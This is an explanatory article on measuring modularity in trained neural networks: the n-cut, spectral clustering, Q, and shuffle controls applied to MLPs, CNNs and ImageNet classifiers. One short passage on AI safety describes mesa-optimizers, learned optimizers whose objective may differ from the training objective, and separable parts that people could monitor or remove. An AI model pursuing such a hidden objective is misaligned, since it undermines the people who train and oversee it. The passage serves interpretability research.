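# Measuring modularity in trained neural networks

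## What counts as a module in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Modularity is the degree to which such a network can be divided into separate parts according to some criterion. Studies of modularity in small image classifiers and large language models have reached different conclusions, partly because the networks differ and partly because researchers use "module" for several different properties.

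### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f. The result is the neuron's activation:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are either raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image, or the activations of other neurons. The function f is often the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The further a weight is from zero, in either direction, the more strongly one neuron affects the other. Neurons are arranged in layers, each taking its inputs from the layer before, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

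Research on modularity repeatedly uses three architectures. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. A convolutional network, used mostly for images, applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. Each output map of a convolutional layer is called a channel, and studies of modularity commonly treat a channel as one neuron. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of words or word pieces. It alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with MLPs, which process each position separately.

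Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. The basic loss depends only on the outputs, so it neither rewards nor penalizes any particular internal arrangement. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained network to find any parts it may have.

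### Four properties behind one word

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to artistic beauty, which everybody values but nobody can define precisely. Sun and Guyon's (2023) survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning*, supports their point about definition. It lists autonomy, specialization, reusability, combinability and replaceability as properties that different fields attach to modules, and notes that authors typically keep only one or two. The safest usage is to define a module as any part of a network that a criterion separates from the rest, and to state the criterion each time.

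Researchers mostly use four criteria to identify modules in trained networks. Structural modularity means strong connections inside groups of neurons and weak connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition and measures it with the normalized cut, an older measure, from the weights alone, without running the network on any data. Functional specialization is the degree to which a part serves one subtask and not others, and assessing it requires observing the network's behaviour. Reuse means that the network uses a single part for an operation wherever the task calls for it. Finally, a part can work alone if it still performs its subtask after the rest of the network is removed.

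Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, start from a stricter set of criteria, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules in the mind. On that account, a module also responds only to certain types of input and has restricted access to information outside itself.

A small imaginary network shows how a group of neurons can have some of the four properties without the others. The network takes a picture of two handwritten digits side by side and outputs the last digit of their sum, so for a 7 and an 8 the right answer is 5. (Filan and colleagues trained real networks on this task.) Suppose the hidden neurons form a left group that recognizes the left digit, a right group that recognizes the right digit, and an adding group that takes in the results of both. No connections run between the left and right groups, so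 they are structurally separate, and each serves one subtask.

Yet this network lacks reuse. Recognizing a digit is the same operation on either side of the picture, but the network has learned it twice, in two sets of weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) found something similar in practice in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They trained networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output both a + b and c + d, and the networks performed the two additions with largely separate weights.

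The left group cannot work alone either. If everything else is deleted, its activations still distinguish a 7 from an 8, but nothing turns them into an answer, because the output neurons give sums and no training example had the left digit alone as its label. Béna and Goodman point out more generally that if a part never trained directly on its subtask and always had input from neurons outside it, it is unlikely to perform the subtask without some retraining, which changes the part's function. Retraining can also make the part look more capable than it was. In their two-digit experiments, retraining just the full output layer gave excellent digit recognition even when the weights underneath were random, so success after retraining may not be evidence of what the original network had learned.

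The same network could instead consist of two halves with no connections between them, each of which recognizes both digits and adds them, with the output averaging the two answers. Judged by its weights, this network divides cleanly in two, and each half can work alone. But neither half is specialized, since each does the whole task. Deleting one half would do almost no damage, so a researcher who looked for important parts by deleting neurons and counting errors would overlook it.

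Specialization without structural separation is just as easy to construct. In the earlier example with left, right and adding groups, suppose two neurons in the left group always have the same activation. If we connect both to one neuron in the right group, with weights of +5 and −5, their contributions cancel for every input and the network behaves exactly as before. With enough such pairs, the two groups will be heavily connected but still behave independently. The opposite mismatch, structural separation without specialization, occurs in trained networks. Béna and Goodman built two-part networks for pairs of digits, controlled how many connections ran between the parts, and found that few connections did not guarantee specialized parts.

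Specialization takes some care to detect, even in the well-ordered version of the adder. Silencing either the left or the right group reduces accuracy to about 10 percent, which is chance, because a random digit on either side makes every final digit of the sum equally likely. Since the error rate is the same for both groups, one has to vary one digit at a time with one group silenced and check whether the answer still changes. Neuroscience has a standard for such cases called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) adopt it as the test for artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

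*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal that most functional measures aim at. In an idealized modular network, every subtask is necessary for good performance on the whole task, a single group of neurons carries out each subtask, and no group carries out more than one. The adder with left and right groups meets these conditions. The adder made of two complete halves breaks the second and third. A real network may meet the conditions in some places and not in others. *Break It Down* (2023) describes a network trained on a task with two subroutines, one for contact and one for number. The contact subroutine appeared to occupy a small subnetwork of its own, while the number subroutine was more spread out.

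The most obvious way to divide a network into modules is to group its neurons. Csordás and colleagues divide the weights instead, reasoning that two computations can pass signals through the same neuron while each uses its own weights to do the work. Saha and colleagues look for separate directions in the joint activity of many neurons, and they report networks whose directions divide cleanly even though their neurons do not. A researcher who finds no modules of one kind may therefore still find modules of another kind.

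### Built-in and emergent modules

Designers can build modules into a network before training. Sun and Guyon describe some systems that answer questions about pictures by assembling a new network for each question from small ready-made ones. For example, a module for "cat" locates the cat, and a module for "above" shifts attention upwards. The most common built-in modules today are the experts in mixture-of-experts models. A layer in these models contains many experts, each a subnetwork, and a small router selects a few of them for each input.

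Building a boundary around part of a network does not determine what that part does. Sun and Guyon describe a failure in which the router increasingly selects the experts that happened to improve early, so those experts get more training and the others end up never being selected. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes the general point that separation in the architecture does not guarantee modules with meaningful roles. Where experts do specialize, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), people have disagreed about whether they cover broad domains such as coding or biology, or handle surface features of syntax. The paper's own analysis suggests narrower roles than either, with experts in early layers dealing mostly with word forms and those in late layers with formatting.

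Emergent modularity is modularity that develops during training in a network that was not designed with modules. The question of whether ordinary trained networks divide into parts concerns only this kind. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report that language, formal, physical and social reasoning draw on largely distinct neurons in models with no such division built in. This finding at least partly contradicts an assumption that Csordás and colleagues had earlier noted among people who build modules in by hand, that networks will not develop them unaided.

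Some methods fall between the two, pushing training towards modules without fixing their borders. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) added a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, which drives many of them to zero. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five arithmetic rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Then they silenced each weight in turn and recorded how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they kept the weights with the largest effects, at most about a quarter of each layer's weights, and silenced the rest.

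The extracted part kept much of its accuracy on the chosen rule and lost accuracy on the others. The pattern held when the inputs were pictures of digit pairs, a task close to the imaginary adder. Without the penalty, the extracted parts preserved their rules less completely, so the modules are partly a result of the penalty. Later layers were more specialized than early ones, which the network still used for several rules.

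These parts almost work alone, partly because the design gave each rule its own output neurons. An isolated part could therefore still output its answer, whereas the left group of the adder has nowhere to send its result.

### Why researchers measure modularity

Most of the work aims to understand networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that reverse engineering a network requires simpler parts that one can study "in relative isolation", and that a network without modularity could not be decomposed into separable functional units. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley thesis, ties the same requirement to reading a network as a computer program with several steps. The parts must be independent enough to make sense separately, so that an analyst could work out each one and then combine the results.

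A network's built-in components do not serve well as modules. Single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) often respond to several unrelated features. Sharkey and colleagues also cite evidence that some representations in language models span several layers.

Modularity also affects how well a network generalizes. When one part performs an operation everywhere, every example of that operation trains it. Csordás and colleagues illustrate this with the expressions a × b and (c + d) × e, where a, b, c and d come from the same range. The sum c + d can be larger than any number in that range, so a network that uses a single multiplier for both expressions trains it on a wider range of inputs and can then compute a × b over that wider range too. In the adder without reuse, if an unusual way of writing a 7 occurred only on the left during training, the right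 group would have learned nothing from it.

Specialization matters for a different problem, interference between tasks. Further training on one task often ruins a network's performance on another, because both depend on the same weights. If the two tasks used disjoint sets of weights, changing one task's weights would not affect performance on the other.

Another motive is AI safety. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a process inside a trained network that compares options by an objective and chooses among them. Training can produce one without anyone intending it, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

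Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. Determining whether a network contains a search therefore requires examining its internal structure, which would be much easier if the search occupied one separable part that people could monitor or remove. The definition does not require such a part, since Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a network that implements an optimization process, not a subsystem or subagent within it.

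## How the normalized cut measures separation in the weight graph

To measure structural modularity from the weights alone, a researcher has to turn the network into a graph, choose a score for divisions of the graph into groups, and search for a division that scores well. Filan and colleagues use the normalized cut, or n-cut, as the score. Shi and Malik (2000) proposed it for computer vision in *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*, which treats splitting a picture into regions as a problem of cutting a graph.

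### Turning the network into a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each edge can have a number. For an MLP, Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its number is the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of +3 and −3 both become edges of 3. Edges have no direction. The graph leaves out biases and any neuron whose weights are all zero. Such neurons are common after pruning, which deletes most of a network's weights, usually the smallest.

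In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. One channel affects a channel in the next layer through a small grid of weights called a kernel slice, and the weight of the edge between them is the sum of the absolute values in that grid (its L1 norm). Many of these networks also apply batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel's signal by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor γ. This rescales every connection into the channel, so Filan and colleagues rescale the weights in the same way before building the graph.

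The construction can also be applied to newer architectures. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) used it on a vision transformer, one MLP block at a time. Each block has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs.

The graph shows the size of each connection but not how much the network uses it. A large weight from a neuron that never activates counts as much as one from a neuron that activates on every input. Rescaling a neuron's weights can also change the graph without changing the network's behaviour.

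### Scoring a partition

The degree of a neuron is the sum of the edges attached to it. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. Writing W(X, X̄) for the total weight of the edges between the group X and everything outside it, the score of a partition into k groups is

n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, X̄_k)/vol(X_k)

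A small example network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ and y₂. The "straight" weights (x₁–h₁, x₂–h₂, h₁–y₁ and h₂–y₂) are each 3, and the crossing weights (x₁–h₂, x₂–h₁, h₁–y₂ and h₂–y₁) are each 1. Each input and output has degree 3 + 1 = 4, and each hidden neuron has degree 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8. The natural partition puts x₁, h₁ and y₁ in one group and x₂, h₂ and y₂ in the other. Each group has volume 4 + 8 + 4 = 16, and the four crossing edges between the groups have a total weight of 4. The n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5.

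Dividing by volume prevents the trivial answer of cutting off a single node. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) explains that minimizing only the weight of the severed edges often produces this answer. In the six-neuron network, cutting off x₁ severs edges with a total weight of 4, the same as splitting the network into its two natural halves. But cutting off x₁ gives a higher n-cut, 4/4 + 4/28 ≈ 1.14, because it severs all of x₁'s edge weight.

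Filan and colleagues give the score a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose we cut every edge in the middle, leaving each of its two neurons a stub with the weight of the whole edge. We then pick one of the k groups at random, and one of that group's stubs with probability proportional to its weight. The probability that the stub belongs to an edge leading out of the group is n-cut/k, which is also the average share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group, here 0.25. This average counts every group equally, regardless of size.

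If connections were unrelated to the groups, a group with a tenth of the network's volume would have about a tenth of its weight on connections within the group and the other nine tenths on connections to other groups. Adding up the fractions that leave each of the k groups gives a baseline of k − 1, whatever the sizes of the groups. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12 groups, so a partition unrelated to the weights should score about 11. Their untrained MLPs scored somewhat lower, between 10.2 and 10.4, because the search finds partitions that score well by chance.

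N-cut values from different papers can differ in scale. Some definitions, including von Luxburg's, put a factor of one half in front of the sum. The number of groups also changes the scale. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the version that the 2021 paper replaced, used four groups, and its untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the n-cut, so a drop during training cannot come merely from the weights growing or shrinking overall.

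### Finding a good partition

Six nodes can be split into two groups in only 31 ways, so one can try them all. The MLPs of Filan and colleagues had 1,818 neurons: 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 and 10 outputs. The number of ways to split those into two groups has more than 500 digits. Minimizing the weight cut between two groups is fairly easy, but von Luxburg notes that requiring the groups to be balanced makes the problem NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time.

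Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. Dividing the neurons into two groups is equivalent to giving each neuron one of two numbers. Spectral clustering lets these numbers take any value, uses standard linear algebra to find the best assignment quickly, and then converts the numbers back into groups.

The calculation starts from the adjacency matrix A, whose entries are the edge weights, and the matrix D, which has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalized Laplacian is

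L_norm = D⁻¹(D − A) = I − D⁻¹A

Suppose we assign a number to each neuron. Multiplying by D⁻¹A replaces each neuron's number with the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by the edges. Multiplying by L_norm therefore gives each neuron's number minus that average. An eigenvector is an assignment for which this difference is the same multiple, the eigenvalue λ, of every neuron's number.

Giving all neurons the same value produces no differences, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The eigenvector for the next eigenvalue cannot give every neuron the same value. If that eigenvalue is small, connected neurons still have nearly equal values, so groups of neurons with different values must have little connection weight between them. If the graph consists of completely separate pieces, each piece can have its own constant value, and the eigenvalue 0 occurs once for every piece.

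Cheeger's inequality uses the second eigenvalue to bound how well a graph can be divided in two. Each division is scored by the share of weight that each group loses, taking the larger of the two shares. The lowest possible score is at least half the second eigenvalue and at most the square root of twice that eigenvalue, so a division that loses little weight exists when the eigenvalue is small but not when it is large. *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan, 2011) extends this to any number of groups, proving that k eigenvalues lie close to zero exactly when the graph has k non-overlapping groups that each lose a small share of their weight. The upper bound becomes looser as k grows.

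To obtain k groups, Filan and colleagues compute the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron one coordinate, which places the neurons as points in a k-dimensional space where strongly connected neurons tend to lie close together. The k-means algorithm then places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The n-cut of the network is the n-cut of this final partition.

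For the six-neuron network, the second eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector assigns +1 to x₁, h₁ and y₁ and −1 to the others. (For x₁, the weighted average of its neighbours' values is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/4 = 0.5, which differs from its own value of 1 by 0.5, matching the eigenvalue.) k-means therefore splits the neurons into these two groups. The n-cut of a two-way partition can never be lower than the second eigenvalue, and this partition's n-cut is also 0.5, so no other two-way partition has a lower one.

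Such a proof is seldom available for larger graphs. Von Luxburg stresses that nothing guarantees the quality of a spectral solution. Her example is a ladder with some rungs missing, which can be divided crosswise by cutting two edges. For a close relative of the n-cut that measures groups by their number of nodes, the spectral method instead splits the ladder lengthwise, cutting all the remaining rungs, and the result gets worse as the ladder gets longer. The reported n-cut of a neural network is therefore an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut, since the algorithm may have missed a better partition. The k-means step also depends on its random starting positions. Filan and colleagues used the best of 10 starts by default, and the best of 100 for large image classifiers, where the clustering was less stable.

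### What shuffling does to the example

Any unevenness in the weights makes some partitions better than others. Filan and colleagues test whether the arrangement of the weights matters by comparing the network with copies in which the weights within each layer are randomly shuffled. One shuffle of the six-neuron network leaves the first layer unchanged and rearranges the second, so that h₁ connects to both outputs with weight 3 and h₂ connects to both with weight 1. This raises the degree of h₁ to 10 and lowers that of h₂ to 6.

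The old groups now score 6/18 + 6/14, or about 0.76. Comparing that with 0.5 would be unfair, though, since the original network had its best partition and the copy did not. The algorithm has to partition each copy afresh. The copy's second eigenvector shows where the new division lies:

| Neuron | Degree in original | Eigenvector in original | Degree in copy | Eigenvector in copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
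| x₁ | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.45 |
| x₂ | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1.34 |
| h₁ | 8 | 1 | 10 | −0.60 |
| h₂ | 8 | −1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| y₁ | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.45 |
| y₂ | 4 | −1 | 4 | −0.45 |

Only x₂ and h₂ have positive values. Together they have volume 10, the other four neurons have volume 22, and the edges cut between the two groups weigh 4. The n-cut is therefore 4/10 + 4/22, about 0.58, and a check of all 31 partitions confirms that this is the minimum. The original network has an n-cut of 0.5, so it is more clusterable than its copy. The cut edges weigh 4 in both networks, so the difference comes entirely from balance. The original divides into two groups of equal volume, while the copy divides into a small group and a large one.

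### A score with chance built in

Network science more often uses another score, called modularity and written Q. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, define it as

Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

where eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all edge weight that lies inside group i, and aᵢ is the group's share of the total volume. If edges fell at random, without regard to the groups, a fraction of about aᵢ² would land inside group i. Q is therefore the weight inside groups minus the amount expected by chance. It is 0 for a division no better than chance and approaches 1 for a very clear one. Newman and Girvan report that networks with real communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

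In the original six-neuron network, 75% of the weight is inside the two groups, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q is 0.25. The copy's best partition by n-cut also keeps 75% of the weight inside the groups, but because one group is so large, 57% is expected by chance, and Q falls to 0.18. The original network divides better by both n-cut and Q.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* warns that it does not use "modularity" to mean Q, but other researchers do apply Q to neural networks. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds a graph of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2, with an edge between two heads if at least one selected communication channel connects them. A search for a high Q divided the 133 heads in the largest connected piece into five groups, with a Q of 0.283, just below Newman and Girvan's typical range. Ten runs with different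 random seeds gave values from 0.264 to 0.285, and the groups varied moderately. All five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, were in the same group in every run.

Researchers still need shuffled copies for comparison, even though Q includes a baseline. That baseline describes a fixed partition, but researchers search many partitions for the best one, which will usually beat chance even in a random graph. The baseline also allows an edge between any two nodes, including two neurons in the same layer, although an MLP has no edges within a layer. Newman later showed in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006) that maximizing Q can also become an eigenvector problem, so Q and the normalized cut differ more in which partitions score well than in how they are optimized.

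### Grouping neurons with similar connections

Most methods for finding communities assume more edges inside groups than between them. No set of neurons from a single layer can meet that condition, because neurons in the same layer never connect to each other. Filan and colleagues avoid this problem by using groups that extend through several layers. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) addresses the same problem by keeping each group within one layer and grouping neurons that take input from much the same neurons and send output to much the same neurons.

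Their method first sets each weight to one if its absolute value reaches a threshold and to zero otherwise. It then fits a statistical model to each layer, including the input and output layers. In the model, each group has a probability of containing any given neuron, a set of probabilities for where its incoming connections start, and another for where its outgoing connections end. The method alternates between estimating which group each neuron belongs to and updating these probabilities, then puts each neuron in its most likely group. In the shuffled six-neuron copy, with a threshold of 2, the outputs y₁ and y₂ would form a group because both connect only to h₁.

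Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on data whose structure they knew. They generated inputs and outputs from three unrelated small networks, merged the data, and trained one network with 45 neurons per layer on it. The method recovered the three parts. When they added links between randomly chosen parts of the generating networks, it still recovered the parts almost correctly with up to seven links, but failed with eight or more. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), again recovered three underlying networks, this time with two hidden layers each.

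They also adapted Q by linking two neurons according to how many neighbours they share, and compared it with the network's error on new data. Across 300 trained networks, higher Q was associated with lower error, with a correlation of about −0.6 at favourable settings. But the data consisted of three independent parts, so a network that mixed them was bound to do worse. The correlation disappeared when the parts' inputs became strongly dependent on each other, and it was only −0.03 on real statistics about Japanese municipalities. A high Q therefore indicates good training only when the task divides into independent parts.

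### Too few groups and tiny groups

Computing the n-cut requires first choosing k, the number of groups. The 2020 version used four groups to save computation while avoiding too simple a division, and the 2021 paper used 12. Filan and colleagues repeated their tests on pruned MLPs with 4, 7 and 10 groups and reached the same conclusions. With two groups, the conclusions changed completely. Trained networks and shuffled copies all scored between 0.31 and 0.33, and no trained network stood out.

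The layers themselves probably explain this. Pruning left about a tenth of the weights in each layer of these MLPs, roughly 20,000 between the inputs and the first hidden layer and 6,600 between each pair of adjacent hidden layers. If all the remaining weights were equally large, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, almost exactly the observed value. Shuffling weights within layers cannot affect this cut, because no weight moves to another layer. A low n-cut can therefore come from dividing early layers from late ones, even in a network with no parallel modules.

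People often choose k by looking for a jump in the eigenvalues. If the first k are tiny and the next is much larger, the graph probably has k groups. Von Luxburg finds that this works well for pronounced clusters but gives ambiguous answers for blurred ones. Even the six-neuron network is ambiguous, because its first three eigenvalues, 0, 0.5 and 1, are evenly spaced.

Tiny groups cause a different error. Dividing by volume penalizes small groups, but a group with almost no outside connections still scores close to zero however small it is. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, showed that this happens easily in sparse graphs. Take a tree (a connected group without loops) of g nodes, with one edge to the rest of the graph. It has g − 1 internal edges, so its volume is 2g − 1, and cutting it off removes only 1/(2g − 1) of that volume.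 Suppose the graph also has two real communities of equal size, in which nodes connect ten times as often within a community as across. Separating them removes 1/11 of each community's volume, while cutting off a tree of seven nodes removes 1/13 of the tree's. The algorithm will select the tree, even though sparse random graphs contain many such trees by chance.

Filan and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained with L2 regularization, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, reasoning that the near-zero score did not reflect the bulk of the network. This removes the obvious cases, but milder ones could remain. Suppose three of 12 groups were small and disconnected, and each of the other nine had 85 percent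 of its weight on connections to other groups. The n-cut would be about 7.7, instead of the 10.2 it would be if all 12 groups had that share, and the network would look much more modular than it is. Reporting the size of each group alongside the n-cut would make such cases visible.

Zhang and Rohe recommend adding a very weak edge between every pair of nodes. These edges greatly increase the share of weight that leaves a small detached group, but barely change that share for a large group. In tests on 37 networks from outside machine learning, the ordinary method tended to split off sets of a few hundred nodes or fewer, while the corrected method found sets of thousands. Zhang and Rohe also hid half of the edges during clustering and used them to check the results. Some of the ordinary method's groups had no internal edges among the hidden half, which means that the algorithm had fitted noise.

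## How trained networks compare with shuffled copies of themselves

A low n-cut can come from a network's architecture or from a few very large weights, so we can't tell from the n-cut alone whether training has arranged the neurons into groups. Filan and colleagues therefore distinguish absolute clusterability, which is how low a network's n-cut is, from relative clusterability, which is how low it is compared with the n-cuts of the network's shuffled copies. Untrained networks of the same shape provide a baseline for absolute clusterability.

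### The shuffle control

Filan and colleagues make 50 shuffled copies of each trained MLP and compute a new partition for each copy. For a convolutional network, they shuffle the edges of the graph, so each kernel slice stays intact but connects a different pair of channels.

A p-value and a Z-score summarize the comparison. The p-value estimates how often a shuffled copy would score as low as the trained network. If r of the n copies do so, the estimate is (r + 1)/(n + 1). With 50 copies it cannot fall below 1/51, so a p-value under 0.02 means the network scored lower than every copy. The Z-score is the distance between the network's n-cut and the average of its copies, in standard deviations of the copies' scores.

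The shuffled copies have the same layer sizes, number of zeros and mix of large and small weights as the original. If the original has a lower n-cut, the positions of its weights must be responsible. This rules out the simplest explanation for a low n-cut after pruning, that any graph with few edges is easier to cut.

But shuffling destroys every pattern in the positions of the weights, including patterns unrelated to groups. For example, the corner pixels in images of handwritten digits are always blank, so a network can have small weights on them and large weights on the central pixels. Shuffling mixes these weights and gives every pixel roughly the same degree. A trained network may therefore differ from its shuffled copies because some of its neurons matter much more than others, even if it has no separate groups.

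The scale of the weights causes another difficulty. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* explains that one can double all the weights into a hidden neuron of a ReLU network and halve all the weights out of it without changing any output. This rescaling can change how well the graph divides. Filan and colleagues corrected for it when they trained networks specifically to be clusterable, but not when they measured ordinary networks.

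### Perceptrons trained on small images

Filan and colleagues trained their MLPs on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They measured each network before and after pruning 90 percent of its weights. They trained some networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, or with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). The table shows averages over five networks trained on MNIST, each divided into 12 groups. All of them classified about 98 percent of new digits correctly.

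| Training | N-cut of network | Average n-cut of copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

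Without a penalty on the weights, every network was more clusterable than all of its copies, including on Fashion-MNIST. But the effect was small in the plain networks. On average, 83.5 percent of a group's connection weight (the n-cut divided by 12) went to other groups in the trained networks, compared with 84.7 percent in the copies. Pruning and dropout together widened the gap, to 70 percent compared with 77 percent. Most of the weight still went to other groups, which fits the earlier description of such networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

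These networks could have been far more separated without losing accuracy. When Filan and colleagues started training from weights that already favoured ten random groups, the pruned MNIST networks reached an n-cut of 5.75, or 48 percent, and classified digits just as well. Ordinary training is evidently unlikely to find such arrangements.

Surprisingly, dropout made the networks easier to divide. A neuron whose inputs may be dropped should do better by relying on many of them, which would spread the connections out and make the graph harder to divide. The 2020 paper found the same effect of dropout with four groups and 320 copies per network, and also showed that the results depend heavily on the data. Of ten pruned MLPs trained without dropout on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only one scored below all its copies, while five scored above all of them. With dropout, nine of ten scored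 below all their copies. Both kinds of network classified only about 42 percent of new images correctly.

### When the copies are the anomaly

In the L1 results, the pruned networks had an n-cut of 10.06 and their shuffled copies only 2.72. The copies' low score is probably misleading, so the gap isn't strong evidence against modularity. The L1 penalty drives most weights close to zero, so a small number of connections carry nearly all the weight. In a working network these connections have to form paths from the inputs to the outputs, which ties the neurons together. Shuffling scatters the connections, and many neurons can end up in tiny clumps with almost no connection to the rest. Each clump scores close to zero, for the reason Zhang and Rohe identified in sparse graphs. If nine of the 12 groups were detached clumps and the other three had 90 percent of their weight cut, the n-cut would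 be 2.7.

The L1 penalty did not always have this effect. On a task with two input numbers and 512 outputs, pruned networks trained with the penalty were clearly more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The networks scored 6.67 and the copies 8.47, where a lower score means more clusterable.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with VGG, a deeper convolutional design, have the same problem even without a penalty. Their average n-cut was 8.19, slightly below the 8.45 to 8.63 of untrained networks, but their shuffled copies averaged 3.82, so the trained networks are not relatively clusterable by the definition. But the copies fell so far below any untrained network that the comparison reflects the effect of shuffling very uneven weights more than the organization of the trained networks.

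The comparison can also mislead when the analyst divides the network into only two groups. With two groups, pruned networks trained on MNIST with dropout scored slightly worse than their shuffled copies (0.332 against 0.323). The best two-way cut probably just separates early layers from late ones, so this result is not evidence that the networks lack parallel groups.

### Convolutional networks

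The result for MLPs mostly did not hold for small convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels on the same two image datasets. Before pruning, plain networks trained on MNIST scored 10.69 and their shuffled copies 10.67. After pruning, the networks scored 10.46 and the copies 10.03, so the copies were easier to divide, and dropout did not reverse this.

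The L2 penalty was the exception. Before pruning, L2 networks trained on MNIST scored 8.05 and their copies 10.25, one of the largest gaps in the study. Pruning eliminated this gap, and the networks then scored 10.75 and the copies 9.76. Detached channels, like the disconnected groups of neurons in some MLPs trained with this penalty, may explain both of the networks' scores. Three such groups among the 12 could lower the score to about 8. Pruning would then delete the detached channels' last weights, which would remove those channels from the graph and raise the score again.

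The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave a clearer positive result, but only with both dropout and pruning. They scored 6.34 and their shuffled copies scored 7.98, which means that 53 percent of a group's weight left the group in the trained networks, compared with 66 percent in the copies. Each of the five networks scored lower than all of its copies. Dropout is standard for this design but pruning is not, and with dropout alone the networks scored higher than their copies.

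### Large image classifiers: reliable but small differences

Filan and colleagues also measured six classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared each classifier with 100 shuffled copies of itself. Five of the six each scored below all of their own copies. One copy matched the sixth, Inception-V3, giving it a p-value of 0.02.

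| Network | N-cut of network | Average n-cut of copies | Z-score (standard deviations below copies) | Weight leaving a group, network | Weight leaving a group, copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 22 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 8 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 2 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 57 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 60 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
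| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 5 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

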